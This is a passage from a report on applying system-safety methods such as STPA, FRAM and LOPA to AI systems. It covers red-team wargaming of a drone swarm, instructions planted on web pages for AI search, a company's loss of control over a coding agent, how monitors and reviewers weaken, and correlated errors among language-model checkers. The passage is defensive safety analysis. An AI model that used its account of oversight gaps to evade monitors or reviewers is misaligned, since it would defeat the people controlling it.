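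The researchers found those harms by examining how developers would train the program. A badly chosen reward might favour quick drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health. A narrow training environment might leave out data from some populations, so the doses would suit those patients less well. This would defeat part of the purpose, since one reason to personalise doses is that clinical trials often exclude minorities and people with several illnesses.

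Many of the storyboard findings concerned how teams work together. In the assumed organisation, a responsible AI team sets requirements for filters that screen prompts and images, and a product team builds the demo. One unsafe control action is providing these requirements too late. In the loss scenario, the responsible AI team has too many reviews to do, so the product team launches with old filter settings, possibly chosen for a different use. The product team also receives no feedback from the filter that screens finished images. The analysis also suggested that filters for English words could influence how the language changes, a possibility the researchers had not seen discussed before. Each of the three parts took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

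Across the cases, Rismani and colleagues sort unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. They made these changes to the four steps:

- **Step one:** the team uses the broader losses and process-based boundaries described earlier.
- **Step two:** a component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. Datasets, filters and learning programs can all appear in the diagram.
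- **Step three:** the four types of unsafe control action stay the same, but whether an action is unsafe often depends on its social context more than on its timing.
- **Step four:** the team also looks for scenarios in which a system gains or changes capabilities, through retraining, an update or wider use, and its safeguards don't keep up.

The claim that the new scenarios in step four are unique to AI seems overstated. STAMP already accounts for systems that change over time, and ordinary software also gains functions through updates. Still, trained models deserve extra attention, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, and developers can't review the differences line by line as they could with code.

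The researchers claim four benefits for PHASE. First, it reveals hazards that an audit of one component would miss. The sepsis model, for example, could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misread its alarm. Second, PHASE includes social harms in the analysis from the beginning. Third, analysts can trace a harm to someone able to prevent it. After a misdiagnosis, they could ask whether the problem lay in the training data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the alarm, or several of these. Fourth, analysts can update the diagram as the system changes.

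These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is the researchers' experience of three analyses, and they acknowledge that STPA already provides the first benefit. They improved the guideline after trying it with graduate students and in workshops. They compared FMEA with STPA on text-to-image models, but they didn't compare PHASE with ordinary STPA. They warn that analysts can leave out the social elements, and suggest having several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare results.

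Some of their hazards would not pass the review described in the previous section. "The physician does not understand the output" is a cause under the handbook's rules, and the hazard is closer to a baby having untreated sepsis. This problem comes partly from dividing the system into small parts. If the system under analysis is data preparation, a mislabelled dataset is a state of the whole system. Small parts make the analysis manageable, but the team then has to connect each one to the harm it could cause elsewhere.

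### Breaking up a learned policy: RL-STPA

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning requires a "radically different approach" to step two. A conventional drone has separate modules for seeing, planning and controlling its motors, so engineers can analyse them one at a time. A drone trained by reinforcement learning can have a single network that turns sensor readings directly into movements, following a learned rule called a policy. There are then no modules to analyse separately, and analysing what the policy would do in every possible situation is impractical.

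They solve this by dividing the mission instead of the network. They train the policy on the whole task, then test it one phase at a time. Analysts can identify the phases from the order of events, from situations in which the network responds similarly, or from expert judgment. For each phase, they list the unsafe control actions, then vary conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays to see when these actions occur. They use the results to set operating limits or change the training, and repeat the process until the policy meets its safety requirements.

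The test case is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and leave the package within half a metre of its target. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. They named four unsafe control actions: the drone doesn't avoid an obstacle, avoids one that isn't there, reacts too late, or reacts with too little force. The network doesn't issue an "avoid" command, so these are behaviours that an observer identifies from the drone's flight. The researchers suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better name.

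They then flew the simulated drone past a tree in different winds:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone's success rate was 90%. The researchers attribute most of the failures to the drone reacting too strongly or too weakly. They conclude that it is safe to deploy in conditions close to those in its training, with obstacles of a similar size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second.

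Their results don't support that conclusion. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone sometimes came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree, which is the first hazard on their list. These flights counted as successes because the drone got past the tree. The no-wind test also had only 20 flights. If the true failure rate were 14%, all 20 would still succeed about one time in 20. An ordinary evaluation might have stopped at the 100% success rate, but checking the flights against the constraints from step one also reveals the close approaches.

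To improve the policy, Senczyszyn and colleagues added training in progressively stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the retraining results for a later paper. They acknowledge that their tests could miss rare failures and that a real forest may cause failures the simulator can't reproduce.

RL-STPA measures when a policy fails, which ordinary STPA doesn't. But it replaces the control structure with phases of a mission, which leaves out the people around the drone. A wind limit is useful only if someone measures the wind and has the authority to keep the drone on the ground. An ordinary control structure, with the whole policy as one box, would prompt the team to ask who that is. Adding these experiments to step four therefore makes more sense than replacing step two with them.

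### STPA for software built on language models

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) have applied STPA to language models with few changes. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analyses a proposed system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can exceed 100 pages. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer.

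In this system, an embedding model converts a question into numbers that represent its meaning, a retrieval program uses those numbers to find relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions in this process. For example, the retrieval program may miss a relevant passage or find it too late, the language model may invent a fact or reveal information it was supposed to withhold, and the user may fail to check the answer.

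Schulker uses this list to choose tests. Developers had plenty of benchmarks and principles to choose from but couldn't easily tell which ones mattered for their system. Schulker compared the 17 unsafe control actions with the available kinds of measurement and found that some measurements had nothing to do with the losses. Schulker also found no research on language models that helped measure security risks such as access by unauthorised people. That finding dates from January 2024, but any deployer can repeat the comparison with current tests.

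The list is less useful for finding how the system might mislead a planner. Only one of the 17 entries concerns the person who checks the answers, and none describes a context. Any language model can give a wrong answer, so a fuller analysis would identify when a planner would act on one without opening the original order, perhaps because the answer cites a real paragraph or the deadline is an hour away.

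SEI has continued to promote STPA, calling it "uniquely suitable for dealing with AI complexity" in the description of its podcast episode *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2025). That claim is stronger than the published cases can support. SEI also warns in the description that even an organisation that runs a language model on its own computers is vulnerable if the system searches the internet, because attackers can plant instructions there. A hazard analysis that considers only accidents would miss such attacks.

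### Adding an attacker: STPA-Sec

William Young, who co-authored the audit described in the previous section, created STPA-Sec to cover deliberate attacks. The analyst follows the usual steps, but in step four also asks how an attacker could cause each unsafe control action. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, reason that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one fix may prevent both. In the constructed clinic, a letter with a wrong dose might be a hospital's mistake or a forgery by someone who wants more opioids. Confirming unusual doses with the hospital would catch either.

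Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, is already common for AI. Walsh and colleagues cite earlier SEI research that found two weaknesses in how people do it for generative AI. Testers tend to attack the model instead of the whole system, and they don't connect their findings to real-world harm.

SEI ran a wargame to see what would happen if both attackers and defenders used system theory. The system was a swarm of drones watching the perimeter of a military base. A single person supervised the swarm through an AI agent, and a computer vision model looked for intruders. The blue team used STPA-Sec to defend the system. The red team used a modified version to plan attacks, without full knowledge of the design.

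The red team began by working out five responsibilities that any such system would have, such as avoiding obstacles and recognising things worth reporting. All five existed in the real design. The teams also listed the same four losses, though the blue team put deaths and injuries first and the red team put leaked information first. The red team identified one hazard that the blue team missed, which was a drone becoming uncontrollable.

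One unsafe control action was that a drone doesn't raise an alert when an unidentified person is present. The red team first proposed disguising intruders as friendly forces, which failed because the blue team had planned to identify its own people with visual tags. The second idea was to confuse the vision model with specially designed patterns. Wargaming couldn't show whether this would work, so the outcome was a recommendation to test it in practice. The third idea was to distract the drone with ambiguous sightings, which it would leave its route to investigate. The blue team had no defence against this, so the attack succeeded. It wouldn't require the vision model to make a mistake, because the drone would be following its instructions.

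The red team identified 21 potential attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the system. The blue team had anticipated 10 of the 21. Ten attacks at least partly succeeded.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks and develop protections. The results only partly support this, because the blue team missed more than half of the attacks and no other team defended the same system with a different method. The wargame gives stronger support for bringing in a second team, since people who hadn't designed the defences found gaps in them despite knowing less about the system.

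### Whether the method itself has to change

Some researchers think that STPA needs extensions for systems that learn. RL-STPA is one such extension. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces another, DeepSTPA, after surveying earlier applications of STPA. DeepSTPA adds control loops to those of ordinary STPA to fill two gaps that the survey identified. Many of the surveyed studies had also modified STPA, for example by combining it with fault trees or bow ties.

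Others use the standard steps and focus on interpreting them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats the language model as one controller among several, alongside the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The unsafe behaviour it examines belongs to the tool around the model, so replacing the model wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Rismani and colleagues write in their abstract that the STPA steps "require targeted adaptations" for AI, but conclude that they "apply readily". Their cases mostly support the conclusion. They found that step three needed little modification and that the original step four was highly effective. In the storyboard case, which revealed the most social harms, they followed the original steps and "did not alter them to specifically uncover social and ethical risks". Those harms came up because the researchers had asked artists and developers what they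 valued.

Most of what PHASE adds fits the handbook's broad definitions of a loss and a controller, so PHASE is closer to a careful interpretation of STPA than to a new version of it. It is still useful, because a product manager with no background in safety engineering would probably not realise that an alarm can change from feedback to a control action when a hospital changes its policy.

The case for substantially changing STPA is strongest where a learned policy acts directly on the world and the team needs to know why it might act unsafely. Discussion alone would not have established that the drone's success rate falls from 95% to 55% when the wind doubles. Senczyszyn and colleagues added a way to gather such evidence by experiment, but they left step one unchanged and used the standard four types of unsafe control action in step three. Neither they nor Rismani and colleagues compared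 their approach with ordinary STPA on the same system, so nobody yet knows how many more hazards either approach finds.

Highly autonomous agents are a harder test, and none of the three PHASE cases involves one. Rismani and colleagues cite a view that such agents are inherently dangerous because people can't meaningfully control them or fully understand the agents' picture of the world, but reply that mapping where people do and don't have control is still valuable. That is reasonable, but if the map shows that nobody could stop an agent in time, the team has to reduce what the agent is allowed to do.

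For most deployments, it makes sense to start with the standard STPA steps and treat the model as one box. The team can then experiment on the model to investigate any unsafe control actions that the team can't explain or prevent from outside the model. If anyone would gain from misusing the system, the team can also ask a separate group to attack it.

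## Analysing the organisation that develops the AI

The clinic in the constructed example excluded its supplier's training of the model from its analysis because it had no control over that training. A company that develops models has to include itself in the analysis. Its staff use its own models to write code and do research, so a model may be changing the software that the company uses to test and monitor models. Whether this is safe depends on engineers, reviewers, safety staff and executives as well as on the model.

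Safety engineers have analysed organisations before. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, modelled the safety culture of NASA's crewed space programme. They also analysed the risks of the Independent Technical Authority, a safety structure that NASA introduced after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, did something similar for an AI company. They imagined a generic developer whose engineers use a coding agent, and pieced together its safeguards from public documents. They then asked how the company could lose control of the agent. In their analysis, a company has lost control when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes to code, infrastructure, tests or deployment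 in time to prevent serious harm.

Carlucci and colleagues list six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, its ethical standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance and human control over its own systems. They leave out injury to the public, treating society as a separate, higher-level system, and argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements. This keeps the work manageable, but a real company should probably add the public's losses. Otherwise its analysts might give more attention to a leak that reduces revenue than to one that endangers people outside the company.

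The analysis used STPA and two methods not yet discussed in this report, STECA and FRAM. It excluded fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no single event to start from, and HAZOP because it needs nodes with a clear intent. HAZOP could still be applied to the steps from the agent's code to the reviewer's approval, but it might not reveal that nobody is responsible for the rules governing those steps.

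### Checking a written concept with STECA

STECA (systems-theoretic early concept analysis) is a method for examining a system that is still only a concept. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), an MIT thesis, introduced it. The input is a concept of operations, a plain-language account of what a system is for and who will do what. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites a defence industry estimate that 70–80% of the decisions affecting safety are made at this stage, when there is too little detail for most hazard analysis methods.

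The analyst goes through the document and asks who or what each passage is about, and whether that person or thing gives commands, carries them out, responds to them or reports back. The answers gradually form a control structure, which the analyst then checks for three kinds of problem:

- **Responsibilities:** a safety constraint that is nobody's job, or a duty that conflicts with one.
- **Incomplete loops:** a controller with no clear goal, no means of acting or no feedback.
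- **Coordination:** several controllers who can give inconsistent commands to the same process.

Fleming and Leveson tried this on an American plan for air traffic control, in which each aircraft would follow an agreed path through space and time. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft on their paths as well as for keeping them apart. If an aircraft has left its path and another has strayed across that path, ordering the first aircraft back fulfils one duty but violates the other. Fleming and Leveson therefore proposed that keeping aircraft apart should always come first, and that its alert should be the more prominent of the two. They also noticed that an aircraft could receive approved paths from both air traffic control and its airline, and suggested that the two should never negotiate with it at the same time.

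An earlier conventional analysis of the same plan listed "human error" as the cause of a mistake by ground staff, which doesn't help a designer decide what to change. Fleming and Leveson chose the examples for this comparison themselves, but the difference in usefulness is clear.

An analyst can ask the same questions about a single sentence. Suppose the constructed clinic's policy said that "the agent's permissions will be reviewed regularly". An analyst using STECA would ask who reviews them, what that person looks at, and whether that person can take a permission away, since the sentence specifies none of these.

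### What the public documents leave out

AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one using current law and the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If they couldn't tell from these sources who performs a governance task, they recorded a gap rather than guess.

The resulting control structure has 15 controllers and 21 rows. Each row gives a control action, who takes it, what it affects and what feedback that controller gets. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. These six rows, simplified, show the pattern:

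| Control action | Controller | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Review code before it joins the shared codebase | Human reviewer | The change itself, an AI reviewer's comments and test results |
| Decide what sensitive resources the model can use | None named | None specified |
| Assess catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | None named | None specified |
| Allow temporary use of a model before a full audit | Executive in charge of safety | None specified |
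| Pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops | None named | None specified |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None named | The incident itself |

The documents describe day-to-day safeguards, such as monitoring and code review, in some detail. Most of the gaps at this level concern whether the safeguards are sufficient, for example whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes. At higher levels of the organisation, the documents name no one responsible for four duties, some of which California law already requires.

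The documents also describe four automatic safeguards: access controls, a list of commands the agent may run, tests that flag risky changes to code, and the restricted environment the agent works in. They don't name anyone who writes or updates the rules for these safeguards. Because reviewers look at one change at a time, a company with nobody responsible for the rules could grant many exceptions that are each sensible without anyone considering their combined effect.

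Carlucci and colleagues also report that nobody has the authority to narrow a model's deployment, although somebody can widen it. Their own table complicates this finding, because it lists restricting the scope of deployment among the decisions of the executive in charge of safety. It is clear only that nobody has the power to pull back a model already in use. That is still a serious gap, because a company would need this power in an emergency.

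These findings don't prove that the duties go undone, because a company may have assigned every one of them without saying so. The researchers limit their findings to the public record. The composite could also make the industry look better than it is, because it can combine one company's well-described monitoring with another's well-described review process. A company that has an owner for each duty could close these gaps by doing little more than publishing a list of job titles.

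### Commands that come too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to a safety team, a software engineer and the coding agent, with the codebase as the controlled process. This structure has seven control actions, and the researchers found 22 ways these could be unsafe.

In the case Carlucci and colleagues discuss most, the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The researchers suggest that the team may recognise the danger but need approvals that take too long, or that the warning may be sitting in a queue. Everyone follows the procedure, and no equipment breaks. Training the safety team to recognise danger wouldn't help in either situation. The company could let the person on duty stop the agent first and justify it afterwards. Carlucci and colleagues also propose a constraint for agents that work faster than people can detect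 and stop a problem. The company must slow such an agent down or hold back its output until people catch up.

Other scenarios would be familiar in any large organisation. Two teams each assume that the other is watching. An engineer knows that the agent should be stopped but would suffer personally for the delay. After missing one incident, a safety team becomes too quick to shut things down, and the false alarms make colleagues less willing to cooperate next time. Judging the safety team only by how fast it reacts could make this last problem worse.

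A language model generated about 250 such scenarios, which Carlucci and colleagues checked, and a separate instance of the model sorted them into 35 general types. The researchers warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They did not rank the hazards or scenarios, because that would require incident records and other data that companies don't publish.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) had already given some reason to try STPA by finding that it can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss.

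### A table of causes

Analysts can use the prompts in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) as a starting point for step four. The prompts are based on a simple control loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI, and they cover the same four parts of the loop as Thomas's scenario classes.

Each row of their table traces the system's violation of a safety constraint back to a feature of AI that could explain it. In one row, a company deploys a system without adequate limits because the AI is so valuable that the company has come to depend on it. According to the accompanying text, managers in this position may know they should take a system offline and still not do it. They may also relax a rule because no accident has happened, when the company has only been lucky.

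Reading the table back from a violated constraint suits a team responsible for one system, while reading it forward from a feature of AI suits a regulator who wants to know what that feature could lead to and where to intervene.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the table on an imaginary intelligence agency. Its AI agent reads the chats of terrorism suspects and flags any that suggest a bomb plot. Human overseers check samples of its work and can change its instructions. In one scenario, the overseers depend so heavily on the agent that they keep using its output despite its errors and never fix the underlying fault. In another, they decide to add new terms for the agent to look for, but testing and approval take so long that the agent misses threats in the meantime. The constructed clinic could have both problems, since neither requires unusual technology.

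Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply to their example, but parts of it are too general to help much. The hazard is nearly always "System safety constraint X not met", so the team has to fill in X. Some rows also end in "human error", the same explanation that Fleming and Leveson found unhelpful in air traffic control. Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary, and they didn't compare it with STPA done without the table.

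They leave several complications to future work, including systems with many agents, AI that assists the human overseers, and the stages before a model goes into operation. They also leave out the managers and regulators above the overseers, except to note that they may supply poor safety constraints. An AI company has all of these complications, so the table would cover only part of its control structure.

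### How ordinary variation adds up

A control structure shows who is supposed to control what, but people's work varies from day to day. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) examines how these variations combine. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel published its basic principles in 2004, originally as a way to investigate accidents. He assumes that work goes well and badly for the same reasons. People never have perfect information or enough time, so they adjust how they work. These adjustments usually make the work succeed, but occasionally several combine to cause harm.

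*FRAM* (2024), guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization, illustrates the method with making coffee. The analyst lists the functions, such as placing the filter and pouring the water, and asks what each one needs: something to start it, conditions that must already hold, resources, rules and time. Two functions are linked when one needs the other's output. The analyst then asks how each output might vary. A badly placed filter may collapse when someone adds the coffee, but people usually notice and straighten it. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to encourage the helpful variations and dampen the harmful ones.

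Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions at their generic company. Developers give the agent tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers decide whether to accept it, and monitors check the agent's sessions. Two background functions provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies. The researchers asked what could happen if every function stayed within its normal range, and found four patterns.

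The most important risk is that the safeguards can all weaken together, because the same policies govern the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors. Under pressure to work faster and reduce false alarms, people grant more exceptions and drop checks that never seem to find anything, while reviewers get more code to read in the same amount of time. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they could let the same problem pass through every layer of protection while the company still believes the layers are independent.

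In another pattern, the company switches to a new model and the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, while the monitors are still set up for the old model. A company that reviews only gradual changes could miss this mismatch.

Over time, the agent's work can become the standard for judging the agent. It writes code, tests and documentation that become part of the codebase, which it reads before its next task. If it keeps making the same kind of mistake, that mistake may start to look normal, and some of the tests meant to catch it may contain it too.

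The remaining pattern resembles the problem the constructed clinic had with the agent's summaries. The agent sends its code with an explanation of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it instead of forming an independent view. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time, so hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem. A company could instead ask reviewers to read the code before the explanation.

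Some of these findings did not require FRAM. The clinic's STPA also found a misleading summary, and STAMP already describes how safety margins erode. FRAM's clearest contribution is the link between safeguards that look separate but depend on the same policies. There is some reassurance that the researchers screened the method's output, because they discarded two candidate patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control.

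FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this would not hold if an agent deliberately worked against its safeguards. None of their four patterns requires such an agent, but a company that worries about one also needs other methods, such as the red teaming described earlier. FRAM also traditionally treats technology as fairly stable and people as variable. The researchers had to drop that assumption because an AI agent varies much as a person does but works at machine speed.

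A bigger limitation is that Carlucci and colleagues never watched anyone work. ICAO recommends FRAM especially for comparing work as people imagine it with work as they actually do it, and notes that the analyst needs detailed information about the system. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they could model only the imagined version. They haven't confirmed that any of their patterns or hazards occurs in practice, and they expect other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same sources.

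A company could check the patterns against its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the agents' work the monitors cover, how long the company takes to act on an alert, how much code the agents produce per reviewer, and how many exceptions to the rules exist and how old they are. If code per reviewer doubles while old exceptions accumulate, the safeguards are probably weakening, even if the company's published framework still lists them all. Since detailed figures could help an attacker, the researchers recommend publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

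## Ranking hazards and judging whether safeguards are enough

A HAZOP or an STPA lists problems but doesn't rank them. The clinic in the constructed example can't fix everything at once, so it has to decide what to fix first and when its safeguards are good enough. High-hazard industries usually answer both questions by estimating how likely each harm is. Researchers disagree about whether such estimates are meaningful for AI, and the study of a generic AI developer left its hazards unranked for lack of data.

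### Risk matrices and priority numbers

A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* reproduces the American military's version, which has four levels of severity and five of likelihood, plus a row for eliminated hazards. Each cell contains a rating from low to high. A "catastrophic" event with a "remote" likelihood and a "marginal" event that is "probable" are both rated serious.

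Managers find a matrix easy to read, but the ratings are only categories, so nobody can add them up or calculate how much a safeguard has reduced a risk. People also interpret words like "remote" differently. Leveson adds that analysts usually rate one failure at a time, so failures that would be dangerous together can each get a low rating. For example, the clinic's misleading summary and its busy day after a holiday could each be rated low, despite the danger when they coincide.

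Leveson compared the official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter with an STPA of the same aircraft. The assessors had rated a loss of flight information on the displays as catastrophic but improbable, because the aircraft had backup hardware and the software's developers had followed a rigorous process. Neither helps if the software's requirements are wrong. The STPA found realistic ways for the failures rated improbable to happen. In another case, a naval vessel went into service based on its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson says the accident sounds like a scenario from an STPA that the project had ignored.

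She calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from projects her own group took part in. But it shows how assessors can rate a hazard "improbable" by leaving out its likely causes. The clinic would make the same mistake if it rated a wrong dose improbable because a pharmacist checks every draft.

FMEA teams often use a risk priority number instead, which is the product of three scores from 1 to 10 for a failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying these scores is unsound because they are only ranks, so a severity of 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 5. Raising the likelihood score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%. The 1,000 possible combinations give only 120 different products, so very different failures can tie.

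A low likelihood score can also push a severe failure down the ranking, as when Chambers ranked an attack on a factory vehicle's sensors below a planning fault. A team that ranks failures by multiplying their scores should review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, even if the product is low.

### Bow ties and LOPA

To judge whether the safeguards against a harm are adequate, a team can start by drawing a bow-tie diagram. In the constructed clinic, the event in the middle might be that a pharmacist approves a dose that a hospital has since changed. The causes on the left include a late letter, a misfiled letter, and a letter the agent overlooked. On the right, the patient takes the wrong dose and falls ill, unless the outside pharmacy queries the prescription or the patient notices that the tablets look different.

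Suppose the clinic has also added an automatic check that compares each draft with the record. The bow tie then shows that only two safeguards, the automatic check and the pharmacist, stand between all three causes and the approval, but it doesn't show how often both would fail.

LOPA provides an estimate. The analyst takes one sequence of events, estimates how often it begins, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

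f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, p₁ to pₙ are the safeguards' failure probabilities, and f is the frequency of the harm. The analyst compares f with a target. If f is too high, the company has to add or improve a safeguard.

The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently of one another and of the initiating event. For example, an alarm and a shutdown valve that rely on the same sensor count as one safeguard, because a broken sensor disables both. Management can also weaken several safeguards at once, as happened at Bhopal.

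Chambers's LOPA for the factory vehicle shows how easily an analyst can claim too much. The initiating event, a navigation error caused by drift, occurs 0.1 times a year. An anomaly detector, a remote operator and an emergency stop button each fail one time in ten, and a separate laser-based collision-avoidance system fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years.

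But Chambers gives the anomaly detector full credit despite warning that it may fail together with the main AI. Without that credit, the vehicle only just meets the target. The stop button needs a person to press it, and if that person is the same tired operator who should have used the remote override, the button may add almost no protection. The estimate then rises to about one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate.

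### The calculation for the clinic

In the constructed clinic, suppose that two of the agent's 800 drafts each day are hazardous, and that the automatic check and the pharmacist each miss one in ten hazardous drafts. If they fail independently, the clinic approves 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 hazardous prescriptions a day, or about 7 a year if the service runs every day.

Suppose that half of the hazardous drafts result from an out-of-date record. The automatic check and the pharmacist both rely on that record, so both miss the error every time, and one hazardous prescription a day gets through. The other half still get through at a rate of 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a day. The total is 1.01 a day, or about 369 a year, roughly 50 times the first estimate.

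The clinic could make this mistake even after careful testing. If it tested both checks only on drafts with up-to-date records, it would correctly find that each misses one in ten, but it would learn nothing about how the checks perform on the other half, whose records are out of date.

The same calculation helps the clinic choose another safeguard. One option is a second automatic check that reads the same record and also misses one in ten. Another, as recommended in the STPA, is to ask patients on the request form whether anyone has changed their medicines. Suppose this question catches four out of five errors caused by out-of-date records, and no others.

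| Safeguards in the constructed clinic | Hazardous approvals a day | Hazardous approvals a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 730 |
| Automatic check and pharmacist, if independent | 0.02 | 7 |
| Automatic check and pharmacist, with half the errors hidden from both | 1.01 | 369 |
| The same, plus a second automatic check of the record | 1.001 | 365 |
| The same, plus the question to patients instead of the second check | 0.21 | 77 |

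The second automatic check barely changes the total, while asking the patient prevents nearly 300 hazardous approvals a year because the patient knows something that isn't in the record. A wrong dose can kill, so 77 hazardous approvals a year is still too many, even though not all of them would injure someone. The clinic would need a faster way to get dose changes from hospitals.

### Using one language model to check another

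Developers often use one language model to check another's work. Recent studies suggest that models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, so the check may not be independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So as models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

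For a safety team, the more useful figure is how often both models accept the same false statement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this for 15 models and give a formula for it:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is LOPA's product, and the second adds the effect of ρ, the correlation between the two models' errors. This correlation is zero if the errors are independent, but it averaged about 0.25 for the models' written answers.

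Suppose the clinic used two language models as its checks, and each missed one in ten hazardous drafts. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1% of the drafts, and the clinic would approve about 7 hazardous prescriptions a year. With a correlation of 0.25, both would miss 3.25%, and the clinic would approve about 24. If they missed exactly the same drafts, it would approve 73. That is still far below 369, because each check here catches nine in ten of all hazardous drafts, whereas an out-of-date record makes each check much worse than it was in testing and also makes both fail together.

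The 0.25 comes from simple true-or-false judgements, so the clinic shouldn't treat it as a measurement of its own system. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text another has written. They also used classifiers that read models' internal activity to test whether choosing a checker from a different model family helps. With one type of classifier, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team would learn more from testing its own pair than from knowing that the models come from different suppliers.

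Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which by a standard formula makes the panel equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many sentences on which people disagree. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

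Using a different kind of model may not prevent correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that when language models score work against written criteria, their errors are correlated with those of models specialised for the task.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. The clinic could ask each model, in separate questions, whether a dose is current and whether it is out of date. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But the test catches only errors that make the models contradict themselves. Given an out-of-date record, both would consistently answer that the old dose is current, so the test would miss the clinic's most serious problem.

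A better test is to plant drafts that the clinic knows to be hazardous, including some with out-of-date records, and count how many get past both checks. If each check misses one in ten and they are independent, about 3 out of 300 should get through. If 30 do, the clinic can't multiply the two miss rates. The clinic can make the second check more independent by giving it different information or a different way of working. For example, a simple program could refuse any dose above the maximum for that medicine, without using a language model or the patient's record.

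### The dispute over probability

The clinic can estimate how many of its drafts are hazardous by reviewing a few thousand old ones, provided the reviewers also see the letters that arrived later. Many AI risks have no such history. Leveson argues that nobody can accurately predict the likelihood of an accident in a new system, because past data describe older systems and people will change how they use the new one. Software doesn't wear out like a valve, so it has no comparable failure rate. She also points out that people judge an event unlikely when they can't easily imagine a cause. She proposes engineering safety constraints instead, as in STPA.

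This argument is strongest for missing requirements and rare events. It is weaker for a task that an agent performs hundreds of times a day, because the team can measure how often the agent gets it wrong, even if they can't explain why.

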